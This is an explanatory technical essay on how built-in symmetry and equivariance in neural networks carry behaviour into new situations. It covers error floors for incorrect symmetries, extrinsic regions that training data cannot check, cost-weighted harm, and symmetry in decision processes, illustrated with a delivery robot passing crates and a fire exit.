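# When symmetry carries safe behaviour into new situations and when it misleads

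## What does it mean to treat two situations as the same?

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some stated property unchanged. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, and a molecule has the same energy whichever way it points. In machine learning, symmetry lets a system apply what it learned in one situation to a transformed copy of that situation without new training. Engineers value this mostly because it reduces the data they need. It also matters for safety, because the system carries safe behaviour into the new situation whether or not that behaviour is appropriate there.

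Suppose a delivery robot in an office corridor often met a crate ahead and to the left during training. It learned to steer right, pass with half a metre to spare and return to its line. It also has an alarm that sounds when an obstacle comes too close. Now, for the first time, it meets a corridor with the crate ahead and to the right, the exact mirror image of the familiar scene.

### Transformations, groups and orbits

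A transformation is a rule that turns each situation into another. Reflection, written r, swaps left and right throughout the robot's scene. If x is the familiar scene, rx is the mirrored one.

The transformations that matter most come in groups. A group contains the identity, which changes nothing, and an inverse for each member, which undoes it. Composing two members (doing one and then the other) always gives a member of the group. The identity and the reflection r form a group of two, because reflecting twice restores the scene and so r is its own inverse. The quarter turns, of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, form a group of four. A turn of 90 degrees followed by one of 180 is a turn of 270. Without the 270-degree turn, the other three would not be a group, because none of them would undo the 90-degree turn. Combining reflections and quarter turns gives the eight symmetries of a square, which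 also apply to a floor plan seen from above or to a Sudoku board.

The orbit of a situation is the set of all situations that the group's transformations can reach from it. Under reflection, the orbit of the crate scene has two members, the scene itself and its mirror image. A scene with the crate in the exact middle of a symmetrical corridor is its own mirror image, so its orbit has one member. Any two orbits are either identical or share no situations, so the orbits divide all situations into separate families.

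### Invariance and equivariance

A function f is invariant when transforming its input leaves its output alone:

f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every input x.

It is equivariant when transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way:

f(gx) = g f(x).

On the right-hand side, g acts on outputs, and the designer has to specify how. Reflection changes the sign of a steering angle. If the robot steers 20 degrees right in the familiar scene, equivariance correctly makes it steer 20 degrees left in the mirrored one. Invariant steering would send it 20 degrees right again, towards the crate. The alarm should be invariant, because a crate 30 centimetres away is still 30 centimetres away in the mirrored scene, and "on" has no left or right. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the transformation leaves the output unchanged.

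van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, made the same division of labour in a standard control task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A pole that falls to the left needs the mirrored push of one that falls to the right, so the network that chooses pushes is equivariant. The network that estimates how well things are going is invariant.

Neither property makes an output correct. A robot that drives into the crate whichever side the crate is on is perfectly equivariant. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* that an equivariant model "may be consistently wrong".

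When the crate is in the middle of the corridor, rx = x, so f(x) = f(rx) = r f(x). The steering angle must then equal its own negative, so it must be zero, and the robot drives straight into the crate. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, give the general result that the output of an equivariant function is always at least as symmetric as its input. The robot can avoid the crate by choosing left or right at random with equal chances, which keeps the distribution of its actions symmetric, or by using an extra input that breaks the symmetry.

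### Sameness without a group

People often call two situations "the same" without having a group in mind. The weaker idea is an equivalence relation, which pairs situations and is reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x) and transitive (if x is equivalent to y and y to z, then x is equivalent to z). Mouchet (2011), in *Reflections on the four facets of symmetry*, matches the relation's reflexivity to a group's identity, its symmetry to inverses and its transitivity to composition. Every group therefore yields an equivalence relation whose classes are the group's orbits.

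The converse also holds, though trivially. Mouchet points out that one can build a group to fit any sorting of situations into classes, for instance by allowing every reshuffling inside each class. But the designer must already know the classes to build such a group. In the robot example, the designer knows the reflection first and can use it to work out which scenes belong together, including scenes nobody has looked at.

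Transformations of language mostly lack inverses. Suppose a designer wants a language model to give the same answer to a question with and without the added sentence "I think the answer is B". Additions like this can be composed, but no further addition removes the sentence. Van der Pol and colleagues use the term semigroup for a set of transformations that can be composed but may lack inverses. Name changes are sometimes reversible. Swapping "Anna" and "Maria" throughout a text can be undone, but replacing every "Anna" with "Maria" can't be if the text already had a Maria, because it merges two people into one. Even a reversible swap preserves the answer only where the names carry no information, so swapping the name in a question about what Marie Curie discovered could change the answer.

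*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) defines an "invariance mapping" on prompts as one that would leave an ideal model's output unchanged, and gives putting an English sentence into the passive as an example. But nobody has an ideal model to check against. *FormInv* (2026), a protocol for testing mathematical reasoning under paraphrase, includes a passive that changed the meaning. The original theorem was that zero divides a natural number n exactly when n is zero. The paraphrase had the number "divided by zero", which reverses the relation, and all four models tested rightly rejected it. Another theorem stated that the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. Its paraphrase left out the kind of number, and the claim is false for complex numbers. A tester who assumed the paraphrases were equivalent would have marked the models down for responding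 correctly to a real difference in meaning.

Another weakness of rewording is that "means nearly the same" is not transitive. Each small rewording in a chain may look harmless, but the last sentence may mean something different from the first.

Some researchers drop the requirement that transformations form a group. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define consistency as a rule that whenever two inputs are related in a chosen way, their outputs must be related in a matching way. For example, two prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences should get answers with the same meaning. The rule does not require inverses or composition. *Categorical Equivariant Deep Learning* (2025) goes further and rebuilds the theory of equivariant networks for symmetries that are partial or cannot be undone. Hong and colleagues test Sudoku boards under all eight rotations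 and reflections, which form a group, but they test code and mathematics problems only in validated pairs of original and rewrite, because those rewrites do not form a closed group.

### Four ways a network comes to have a symmetry

The most direct way to make a network respect a symmetry is to build it into the architecture by having parts of the network share weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the robot has left and right sensors, whose readings L and R grow as an obstacle on that side comes nearer, and steers by aL + bR, where a positive result means right. Reflection swaps the readings and must flip the sign of the result, so aR + bL = −(aL + bR) for all readings. This means b must equal −a, so steering becomes a(L − R), with one weight instead of two. Whatever the robot learns from crates on the left then also determines its response to crates on the right. The alarm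 should stay the same under reflection, so it needs b = a, which gives a(L + R). Van der Pol and colleagues solve the same kind of equation numerically for whole layers, and a stack of equivariant layers is also equivariant.

This began with convolutional networks, which apply one filter at every position of an image, so shifting an object shifts the response. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) trace the development from these networks to the group equivariant networks of Taco Cohen and Max Welling, who extended this filter sharing to rotations and reflections in 2016.

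Shared weights guarantee the symmetry on every input, seen or unseen, because no setting of the weights can break it. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) proves that if the world has the symmetry too, such a network's relative error in predicting how a scene will change is the same at every orientation, before, during and after training. In the experiments, Wang trained models on a narrow range of orientations and tested them on the rest. The equivariant model's error at the worst unseen orientation was 1.00 times its error on the familiar ones. For an ordinary network, the median factor was 12.7 in two dimensions and 17.2 in three. But the equivariant model was only moderately accurate, and the symmetry extended that accuracy to new orientations without improving it. In three dimensions, its relative error was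 about 0.43 at every orientation, on a scale where 1 is the score for predicting that nothing changes. Shared weights also don't guarantee that the symmetry is true of the task, which is why *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) separates correct equivariance, where the model's symmetry agrees with the true answer, from incorrect equivariance, where it contradicts it.

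Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples without changing the architecture. The robot's designers would mirror every recorded scene and flip the recorded steering. This is easy and often effective. In Wang's tests, augmentation over the full range of rotations brought the error factor down to between 1.06 and 1.46. But it does not guarantee that the network will respect the symmetry on new inputs. Nordenfors and Flinth (2025), in *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance*, explain part of the reason. Under idealised training on fully augmented data, a network that starts out exactly equivariant stays equivariant. But the equivariant settings need not be stable, so a network that starts slightly off them may drift further away.

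Augmenting when the network is in use, as well as in training, can make the equivariance exact. The robot would run its steering network on the scene and on the mirrored scene, flip the second answer back and average the two. The result is equivariant whatever the network does, so this belongs with the built-in methods, though it needs one run per transformation. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) compared the variants on a task with rotated inputs. Augmentation in training alone did not reach the target that an equivariant model reached, and averaging over the orbit at test time removed the difference. This result holds for simple networks that pool over the orbit at the end, but not for those that keep equivariant features in their inner layers.

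The third option is a consistency penalty, a term the designer adds to the loss (the quantity that training reduces) that grows when the network's responses to x and gx don't match. Consistency training of language models applies this idea to pairs of prompts. The penalty has to be balanced against another training objective, because a network that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly invariant. Moskalev and colleagues tested a penalty on rotated images of handwritten digits. With augmentation alone, accuracy was 94.0% and the mismatch between raw outputs for rotated copies was 98.6 on their scale. A penalty cut the mismatch to 0.02, but accuracy fell to 87.9%. The network had become less sensitive to input changes in general, not only to rotation.

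A penalty on outputs applies only to the training inputs, so it doesn't guarantee invariance on other inputs either, although in Moskalev and colleagues' tests the invariance held up under a severe shift in the inputs. Nordenfors and Flinth penalise the weights directly. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, augmentation combined with a strong enough penalty on the non-equivariant part of the weights drives a network to exact equivariance. But to apply that penalty, the designer must already know which weights are equivariant, and finding that out is most of the work of building the symmetry into the network.

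Finally, a network may learn a symmetry without help if the data already contain it. *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) reports this for ordinary convolutional networks that reconstruct fine detail in turbulent flow. Eddies occur in many orientations, which has much the same effect as adding rotated copies to the data, and the networks came closer to rotation symmetry as the number of training samples grew. The effect was weaker close to a wall, where the flow has preferred directions. Learning a symmetry this way is not guaranteed and can fail badly. Hong and colleagues gave partly solved Sudoku boards to language models that fill in blanks in any order. On the hardest boards, three of the models each solved about 99% in at least one of the eight orientations, but only 12.9% to 23.8% in all eight.

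### Looks, behaviour and safety

The standard description of a system that acts over time, such as a robot, is the Markov decision process. A state s is the situation at one moment, such as the positions of the robot and a crate. An action a is something the system can do in that state. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward R(s, a) scores the action numerically, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

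A decision process has a symmetry when transforming states and actions together changes neither part:

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a).

If both equations hold everywhere, mirroring the best behaviour in one scene gives the best behaviour in its mirror image. Whether they hold depends on the world and the reward, and we cannot determine this from a camera image.

Two scenes can look like mirror images but behave differently. If the robot's left wheel is worn and drags, the mirrored steering command does not produce the mirrored path. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a similar case, in which the state records only the positions of an agent and its goal. When both positions are rotated by 90 degrees, the rotated action still works for one agent but sends another into an obstacle.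 The state did not include the obstacle, so the obstacle did not rotate with the agent and goal.

Two scenes can also look and behave like mirror images but differ in what is safe. Suppose the corridor has identical doors on either side, and the one on the left is a fire exit that the robot must never block. The robot rolls equally well in front of both. But the states in front of the fire exit belong to the hazard set, the states that the system must never enter, and their mirror images do not. A perfectly equivariant robot that learned to wait by the right-hand door will wait by the fire exit when the scene is reversed. The reward equation reflects this difference only if somebody included the fire exit in the reward. Conversely, if one wall is painted red, the two crate scenes no longer look like mirror images, but the mirrored manoeuvre is just as safe as before.

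## When does a built-in symmetry help, hurt or go untested?

The same symmetry that makes the robot wait by the fire exit also lets it pass crates safely on either side, so a symmetry can be right for one scene and wrong for another within a single task. Wang and colleagues developed a theory in 2023 to handle such cases, in which they classify each pair of an input and a transformation as correct, incorrect or extrinsic equivariance. They also calculate the error that a network with a wrong symmetry cannot avoid, however long it trains.

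### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic pairs

Let f(x) be the true answer for an input x, and p(x) the probability that x turns up in the data. Suppose a network respects a group of transformations, g is one of them, and x is an input that does turn up. The network's equivariance at x under g is

- correct if gx also turns up and f(gx) = g f(x);
- incorrect if gx also turns up and f(gx) ≠ g f(x);
- extrinsic if gx never turns up, so that p(gx) = 0.

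Each pair has exactly one of these properties. A digit classifier that ignores half turns gives an example of each. A 0 turned by 180 degrees is still a 0, so that pair is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, which has a different label in the data, so that pair is incorrect. A 4 becomes a shape that nobody writes as a digit. The classifier must label it a 4, and no example in the data confirms or contradicts this, so that pair is extrinsic.

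Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, originally defined the three terms for whole tasks. Under that definition, one conflicting pair makes the symmetry incorrect for the entire task, so the 6 alone would make it incorrect for all ten digits. The pairwise version lets a designer ask how much of the task the conflict affects.

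### The error that a wrong symmetry forces

An invariant classifier gives one label to a whole orbit. If the members of the orbit have different true labels, it must get some of them wrong. The best it can do is choose the label that carries the most probability and accept errors on the rest. For an orbit O, the smallest probability it can get wrong is

k(O) = the minimum, over all labels y, of the total p(z) for members z of O with f(z) ≠ y.

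Wang and colleagues call this the total dissent of the orbit. The orbits don't overlap and together cover every input, so adding up their dissent puts a floor under the error rate:

error rate ≥ the sum of k(O) over all orbits.

For continuous inputs, the sums become integrals. The best label need not cover a majority of the orbit. If three labels cover 40%, 35% and 25% of an orbit, the classifier does best by choosing the first, which still gets 60% of the orbit wrong. A network flexible enough to represent any invariant function can reach the minimum error exactly, but no amount of data or training can take it lower.

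The paper gives an example with four inputs and a two-element group, whose non-trivial member swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The inputs x₀ and x₁ have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4. The other two share a label and have a combined probability of 0.3. An invariant classifier must give x₀ and x₁ the same label, which adds 0.4 to its error rate if it uses x₀'s label and 0.3 if it uses x₁'s. The smaller value, 0.3, is the dissent of that orbit, and the other orbit has none. Every invariant classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 30%, while an unconstrained one could classify all four inputs correctly.

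When the answer is a number, the same reasoning gives a lower bound on the mean squared error. An invariant network outputs one value c for every input in an orbit. The mean squared error over the orbit is smallest when c is the probability-weighted average of the true values of f, and the error that remains is their variance. So the overall mean squared error is at least the sum, over all orbits, of the orbit's probability times the variance of f within it.

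An equivariant network has more freedom, because its output may change along the orbit in the prescribed way. Its floor is the variance of the true answers after the transformation in each has been undone, g⁻¹f(gx). (This simple form holds when the transformations preserve lengths, as rotations and reflections do.) Suppose the delivery robot's worn wheel makes 20 degrees right the correct steering in one scene and 10 degrees left in its mirror image, and both scenes are equally likely. Undoing the reflection turns the second answer into 10 degrees right. The average is 15 degrees right, so the best equivariant robot steers 15 degrees right in the first scene and 15 degrees left in the second. It is 5 degrees off in both, with a mean squared error of 25. The best invariant robot would steer 5 degrees right in both, be 15 degrees off each time, and have a mean squared error of 225. Wang and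 colleagues checked both regression bounds on 100 randomly generated functions. The trained networks' errors were 1.002 times the floor for invariant networks and 1.001 times for equivariant ones.

*Exact Symmetry as Algebra* (2026) proves a companion result for the opposite mismatch, in which the truth is symmetric and the network isn't. Suppose a designer runs the network on all the transformed copies of one input and undoes the transformation in each prediction. The network's mean squared error over that orbit is at least the variance of the resulting predictions. Calculating this variance doesn't require the true answers, so a designer who is sure of the symmetry can use disagreement between copies to prove that a network is wrong, but can't conclude from agreement that it is right.

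### Digits and robots

To test the classification bound on real images, Wang and colleagues trained a network that is invariant under all eight rotations and reflections of a square, alongside an ordinary convolutional network of similar size. On printed digits, the theory predicts that the symmetry causes errors only on 6 and 9, where the symmetric network should get half the images wrong. These two digits make up a fifth of the data, so its predicted accuracy is at most 90%. It scored 92.5% overall, against 96.6% for the ordinary network. The whole loss came from the two conflicting digits. The symmetric network scored 63.1% on 6 and 76.2% on 9, while the ordinary network scored 94.9% and 96.1%. The two networks were about level on the other eight digits, and the symmetric one did better on 8.

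The network's overall score of 92.5% exceeded the supposed 90% ceiling, so one of the assumptions behind that ceiling was slightly off. The paper's explanation is that a turned 9 differs a little from a 6 in some fonts. The differences are larger in handwriting, where the symmetric network reached 93.7% on 6 and 95.3% on 9. But handwriting also brought conflicts that print did not have. A flipped 2 can look like a 5, and accuracy on 2 fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. A 4 can pass for a 7 after a quarter turn and a flip, and both digits lost accuracy. Checking the symmetry on printed digits would have suggested a problem with 6 and 9 but not with 2, which lost the most accuracy.

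There is some disagreement over whether the 6 and the 9 are an incorrect or an extrinsic mismatch. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) treats them as distinct shapes that look alike. On that view, a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is still a 6, in an orientation that doesn't occur, so the mismatch is extrinsic. The handwriting scores give this some support, because a network could not get more than 90% of both digits right if they were truly contradictory. Whether a mismatch is incorrect or extrinsic therefore depends on how finely the inputs distinguish cases. A sharper camera can turn a contradiction into a difficult but possible distinction, and a blurrier one can do the reverse.

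The robot experiment mixes two jobs. In stacking, a simulated arm puts a green triangle on a blue cube. If the scene is mirrored, the mirrored movement is right. In sorting, the arm pushes a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right. Mirroring the scene doesn't change which side each object belongs on, so the mirrored movement is wrong. The colours show which job it is, but an equivariant policy that pushes the red cube left in one scene must push it right in the mirror image. Both scenes occur equally often, so the policy can succeed in at most half of the sorting episodes. If a share c of all episodes are stacking, success is at most c + 0.5(1 − c) = 0.5 + 0.5c, or 75% for an even mixture. The equivariant policy's measured success followed this line closely as c varied, while an ordinary network's success stayed roughly level. The calculation treats each sorting episode as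 a single choice, so it leaves out errors that build up over successive decisions.

### When a false symmetry is still worth having

The floor concerns the best network that a symmetry allows. A real network learns from limited data and may fall well short of that best, and this is where a symmetry helps. Wang (2026) compared an equivariant and an ordinary network on a simulated system with an exact symmetry. The equivariant network reached a relative error of 0.210 from 32 examples, while the ordinary network's best was 0.233, from 512 examples. *Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* (2026) estimated, from 60 samples, how measurements at different times of day vary together. The simulated data had an exact fourfold symmetry, and imposing it cut the mean squared error by 66%.

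These gains depend on having the right symmetry. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* tests whether any constraint of the same strength would help. The task was to classify points on a ring whose labels repeat at regular angles. One network averaged its answers over copies rotated by the correct angle. Another, with the same weights, number of copies and computation, rotated the copies by 0.7 times that angle. This second network learned less efficiently than a network with no symmetry at all. The study is exploratory, but its author is most confident in this result.

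Between a true symmetry and a badly misaligned one lies the common case, a symmetry that nearly holds. Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *The Symmetry Budget*, study one simple enough to solve exactly. The task is to learn a linear map on signals of length d, arranged in a circle. A network that respects every shift around the circle has d weights to learn, and an unconstrained one has d². With n samples and noise of size σ, the error from estimating the weights is about σ² times their number divided by n. The true map is a symmetric one of size 1 plus an asymmetric part of size ε, which the symmetric network cannot represent, so it also pays a fixed ε². The two networks do equally well when

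ε² + σ²d/n = σ²d²/n, which gives n = σ²d(d − 1)/ε².

The false symmetry helps below that number of samples and hurts above it. With d = 12 and σ = 0.5, the predicted crossover for an asymmetry of 0.1 is 3,300 samples, and Mohammad and colleagues measured it at 3,357. For an asymmetry of 0.4, the prediction is 206 and the measurement 224. A small non-linear network behaved similarly. At 800 samples, the symmetric version had an error of 0.0243, compared with 0.0323 for the unconstrained one. At 3,200 samples, the symmetric version's error had fallen only slightly, to 0.0234, while the unconstrained version's had fallen to 0.0108.

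Mohammad and colleagues tested partly symmetric networks, such as one that respects only every third shift, on maps whose symmetry was partly broken. When the asymmetry had no pattern, either the fully symmetric or the unconstrained network performed best in all 60 combinations of sample size and asymmetry they tried. A partly symmetric network performed best only when the true map had a smaller symmetry, in which case the network with that smaller symmetry was best from about 80 to 2,500 samples.

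*Equivariance, Curvature and Symmetry in Functional Covariance Estimation* reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Building in a symmetry removes errors due to noise, which more data would also remove, but a false symmetry leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The larger the sample, the smaller the asymmetry one can safely ignore. A symmetry may therefore be a sensible choice for a prototype trained on a few hundred examples and later be the largest remaining source of error in a product trained on far more.

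### Symmetries that reach beyond the data

An extrinsic pair does not raise the error floor, because the transformed input never occurs and the network therefore makes no error on it. Still, in experiments the symmetry constraint has ranged from very useful to very damaging.

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that a built-in symmetry can help even when it doesn't match the data exactly. They showed a network two pictures of the same three coloured ducks, the second with the whole group turned by some multiple of 45 degrees, and asked it for the angle. When the camera is directly above, rotating both pictures together doesn't change the answer, so invariance to picture rotation is correct. When the camera is tilted, turning the ducks is no longer the same as rotating the picture. The invariance is then called extrinsic, because a rotated picture is one the camera would never produce. The symmetric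 network still beat an ordinary one with every such distortion they tried, most clearly when examples were few. Adding rotated pictures to the ordinary network's training data nearly closed the gap.

Another distortion made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the sign of the answer whenever the yellow duck stood to the left of the orange one. Two of the eight angles, 0 and 180 degrees, are their own negatives and cause no conflict. For the other six, half of each orbit has one label and half has its negative. A network with the built-in symmetry can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%, and the ordinary network outperformed it.

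The pattern held for robots that learn by trial and error. On five manipulation tasks seen through a tilted camera, an equivariant learner did better than all the alternatives tested. Its advantage shrank as the camera moved from overhead to 15 degrees above the table, most steeply below 30 degrees. When the environment randomly flipped the image but not the scene, which makes the symmetry incorrect, the equivariant learner could barely learn.

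A year later, Wang and colleagues found a case where the symmetry hurts. They returned to the sorting task and coloured the two halves of the workspace in shades of grey. They divided the grey scale into ten bands and drew the left side's shade from the odd bands and the right side's from the even ones. Mirroring a picture puts its shades on the wrong sides, and no such picture occurs in the data, so the symmetry contradicts nothing in the data and the floor is zero. Yet the equivariant policy succeeded in only 71.5% of trials, against 99.5% for an ordinary network. An ordinary network can tell left from right by position in the picture. The symmetry rules that out, so the equivariant policy has to learn which of the ten greys belong on which side.

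A four-point example shows how a built-in symmetry can hurt. In three-dimensional space, two points with one label lie above a horizontal plane, and two with the other label lie below it. A linear classifier can use the plane to get all four right. If the classifier must ignore whether a point is above or below the plane, only the horizontal positions are left. These form the corners of a square, with each label on a pair of opposite corners. No straight line separates the labels, so the best linear classifier gets three right. A more flexible network could draw a curved boundary, but it would have to learn a harder problem than the original one.

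Lawrence and colleagues show that a built-in symmetry can hurt even when the true answers respect it everywhere. In their linear model, the answer depends only on features that the transformations leave unchanged. But other features, such as orientation, may be correlated with those, and an unconstrained model can use them to improve its estimate, while a symmetric method cannot. The effect also depends on how the symmetry is imposed. With more samples than features, training on all transformed copies always helped, while fitting an ordinary model and averaging its answers over the copies at test time could make the expected error arbitrarily large if the features were strongly correlated. They also cite a 2024 theorem by Shao and colleagues that, when the symmetry is extrinsic and under certain assumptions about what the learner can represent, no equivariant learner makes the best possible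 use of its examples.

The ducks and the grey workspace seem to differ in whether the imposed symmetry approximates a real one. Ducks can turn without changing the answer, and rotating the picture is a distorted version of turning the ducks, so the constraint pushes the network towards features that matter. Sorting has no left–right symmetry to approximate, so the constraint only removes information. This is a plausible reading of a handful of experiments. The 2023 paper leaves for future work the general question of when extrinsic symmetry helps.

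### Counting errors and counting harm

The theory was made to predict accuracy, and its papers draw no conclusions about safety. What follows is an inference from it.

The floor gives every error the same weight. Suppose a system treats an orbit of 100 equally likely requests as equivalent, but proceeding is harmless for 99 of them and harmful for one. Assign a loss of 1,000 to a harm and 1 to a needless refusal. An invariant system must give all 100 requests the same answer, so it can either proceed with all of them or refuse them all.

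| Policy for the whole orbit | Error rate | Average cost per request |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 1% | 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 |
| Always refuse | 99% | 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 |

Always proceeding is the best an invariant system can do by the theorem's measure, because it achieves the minimum error rate of 1%. But its loss is about ten times that of always refusing, which has the worst possible error rate. Choosing at random between the two doesn't help, because the loss then lies between 0.99 and 10. When a harm counts more than 99 times as much as a refusal, always proceeding has the higher loss, yet a system trained to minimise errors still settles on it.

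The proof doesn't require all errors to carry equal weight, so one can replace the probability of a wrong label with its expected loss and take the minimum again. This gives a lower bound of 0.99 per request for this orbit. An unconstrained system that recognised the one harmful request would have zero loss, so the symmetry adds 0.99 per request at best, and 10 if the system has learned from error rates alone.

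Ordinary testing often misses this kind of conflict. A random test of 100 requests from the orbit has about a 37% chance of missing the harmful one (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). When that happens, the system that always proceeds gets a perfect score and the symmetry looks correct. Reducing the chance of a miss to 5% takes about 300 requests.

*On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extends the 2023 bounds from errors to confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between reported confidence and accuracy. In the paper's set-up, the network's confidence is invariant along with its label, so it is the same for every member of an orbit. In the example, a system that reports "harmless, 99% sure" for all 100 requests is perfectly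 calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate the harmful request from the other 99. The figure is still useful, because a 1% chance of harm can justify refusing the whole orbit if the harm is serious enough.

Calibration may also fail. Berman and colleagues tested an invariant network on artificial data made of points on interleaved spirals, varying the shares of correct and incorrect pairs. Where few pairs were correct, accuracy was below about 70% and the calibration error reached 25%. They built the data to show that this can happen, so the result is not evidence that it usually does. On photographs of galaxies, for which every rotation is a true symmetry, networks that respected more rotations were generally more accurate, but their calibration showed no consistent trend.

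In the experiments, mismatched symmetries also made networks worse at distinguishing uncertainty due to randomness in the world, which no model could remove, from uncertainty due to the network's lack of knowledge. This happens because a network that cannot distinguish the members of an orbit cannot tell conflicting labels within that orbit from noise. An engineer who reads the network's uncertainty estimates may then conclude that the task is inherently unpredictable, when the network's built-in symmetry prevents it from distinguishing the inputs.

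### New situations fall where the data cannot check

The theory is also limited by its assumption that the distribution p is the same in training and in use, which Wang and colleagues state and Berman and colleagues keep. Under this assumption, extrinsic pairs affect only efficiency, because the transformed inputs never occur. But the reason to trust symmetry with safety is that it carries behaviour into situations absent from training, which are the theory's extrinsic region. Once those situations start to occur, each extrinsic pair becomes either correct or incorrect, and the training data cannot show which. This too is an inference from the theory.

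Suppose the delivery robot has only encountered crates on the left, and so has learned only to steer right. In one building, steering left around a crate on the right is just as safe. In another, the left side of the corridor ends at an unguarded stairwell that the camera doesn't show. The training data from the two buildings can be identical, in which case the training losses, the scores on held-out data and the resulting robot are identical too. Because of its built-in symmetry, the robot will steer left around the first crate it encounters on the right, whether or not there is a stairwell on the left.

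Weighting errors by their severity does not solve this. If the harmful one of the 100 requests never appears in training, the 99 that do appear all have the same label, so the floor is zero. In training, proceeding carries no penalty, each refusal carries a penalty of 1, and the penalty of 1,000 for harm never applies. Training with the right penalties therefore produces the system that always proceeds. If all 100 requests are then equally common in use, its penalty averages 10 per request.

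An unconstrained network has no label for the missing request either, so the symmetry isn't the reason the label is missing. An unconstrained network could respond to an unfamiliar input in any way, and its confidence may or may not drop, whereas an invariant network gives the input the same output, with the same confidence, as its familiar counterparts. The designer wanted this behaviour, but if the symmetry is wrong, nothing in the output can show that the input is new, because the output is the same as for a familiar one.

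*Certified World Models* (2026) shows a built-in symmetry both helping and hurting in a simulation where the experimenters controlled the physics. Networks learned to predict motion in a bowl-shaped force field from examples covering a narrow wedge of directions, and were then tested on the full circle. When the bowl was perfectly round, the equivariant network's error outside the wedge was between 68 and 320 times smaller than an ordinary network's. When the experimenters made the bowl steeper along one axis, the equivariant network's error outside the wedge rose smoothly with the asymmetry. The equivariant network remained more accurate until the asymmetry reached somewhere between 0.01 and 0.06 on their scale, depending on the run, after which the ordinary network did better.

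The smooth rise is reassuring for nearly symmetric physical systems, where a small asymmetry changes the right answer only slightly. It is less reassuring where the right answer changes abruptly, as it does between a door and a fire exit. The threshold is also low and varies between runs, so a designer would need to know fairly precisely how asymmetric the world is in directions that nobody has sampled.

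Formal guarantees often rest on assumptions that exclude extrinsic regions, where transformed copies of real inputs never occur. *Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić and colleagues, 2025) proves how accurately an equivariant network can learn from a given number of samples, including how well it estimates its own uncertainty. The proof assumes that the relation between inputs and answers is symmetric and that every input is as likely as its transformed copies. The second assumption rules out an extrinsic region.

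Lawrence and colleagues test whether a dataset covers all orientations evenly, without using any labels. They transform a random half of the data and train a small classifier to tell which examples were transformed. If the coverage is even, the classifier can only guess, and scores 50%. If every object appears in a single orientation, it scores close to 100%. With a finite group the maximum is slightly lower, because a random transformation sometimes changes nothing. For the eight symmetries of a square, it is 93.75%. They tested widely used datasets of molecules, materials and three-dimensional shapes, and found all of them far from evenly spread under rotation.

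A high score is rarely alarming for molecules, since physics gives an independent reason to believe that energy does not depend on orientation. Where no such reason exists, a high score means that the symmetry will determine the network's output in cases nobody has checked, and the score does not measure whether those outputs are correct. In principle, the same classifier could also monitor a system in use and flag inputs that look transformed, which an invariant network cannot do.

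## When does a safety guarantee carry over for a system that acts over time?

The error floors for correct and incorrect equivariance apply to one decision at a time. A robot makes thousands of decisions in a row, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Safe behaviour carries over to a mirrored corridor only if everything that follows the first steering command is mirrored too, including how the robot moves and where it can wait safely.

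### Carrying the best policy along an orbit

A decision process is group-invariant if the two symmetry equations, R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and P(gs′ | gs, ga) = P(s′ | s, a), hold everywhere.

Wang, Walters and Platt (2022) draw two consequences from this in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*. The first is that Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a), where Q*(s, a) is the expected total of discounted rewards if the system takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The second is that transforming the best action in s by g gives the best action in gs.

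The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. With one step left, Q* is the reward, which is the same for a pair and its transformed copy. Suppose the claim holds with n steps left. With n + 1 steps left, the value of a pair is its reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to. The transformed pair earns the same reward and reaches gs′ with the same probability as the original reaches s′. By assumption, gs′ and s′ have equal value with n steps left, so the two pairs also have equal value. The claim therefore holds for any finite number of steps. It extends to an unlimited number because discounting makes rewards after very many steps negligible.

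An optimal policy need not be equivariant when two actions are equally good in a state s, because it may choose one of them in s and the mirror image of the other in the mirrored state gs. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) therefore states only that at least one deterministic optimal policy is equivariant. Even this claim needs an exception for states that are their own mirror image. When the crate is in the exact middle of the corridor, for example, an equivariant policy has to pick a side at random.

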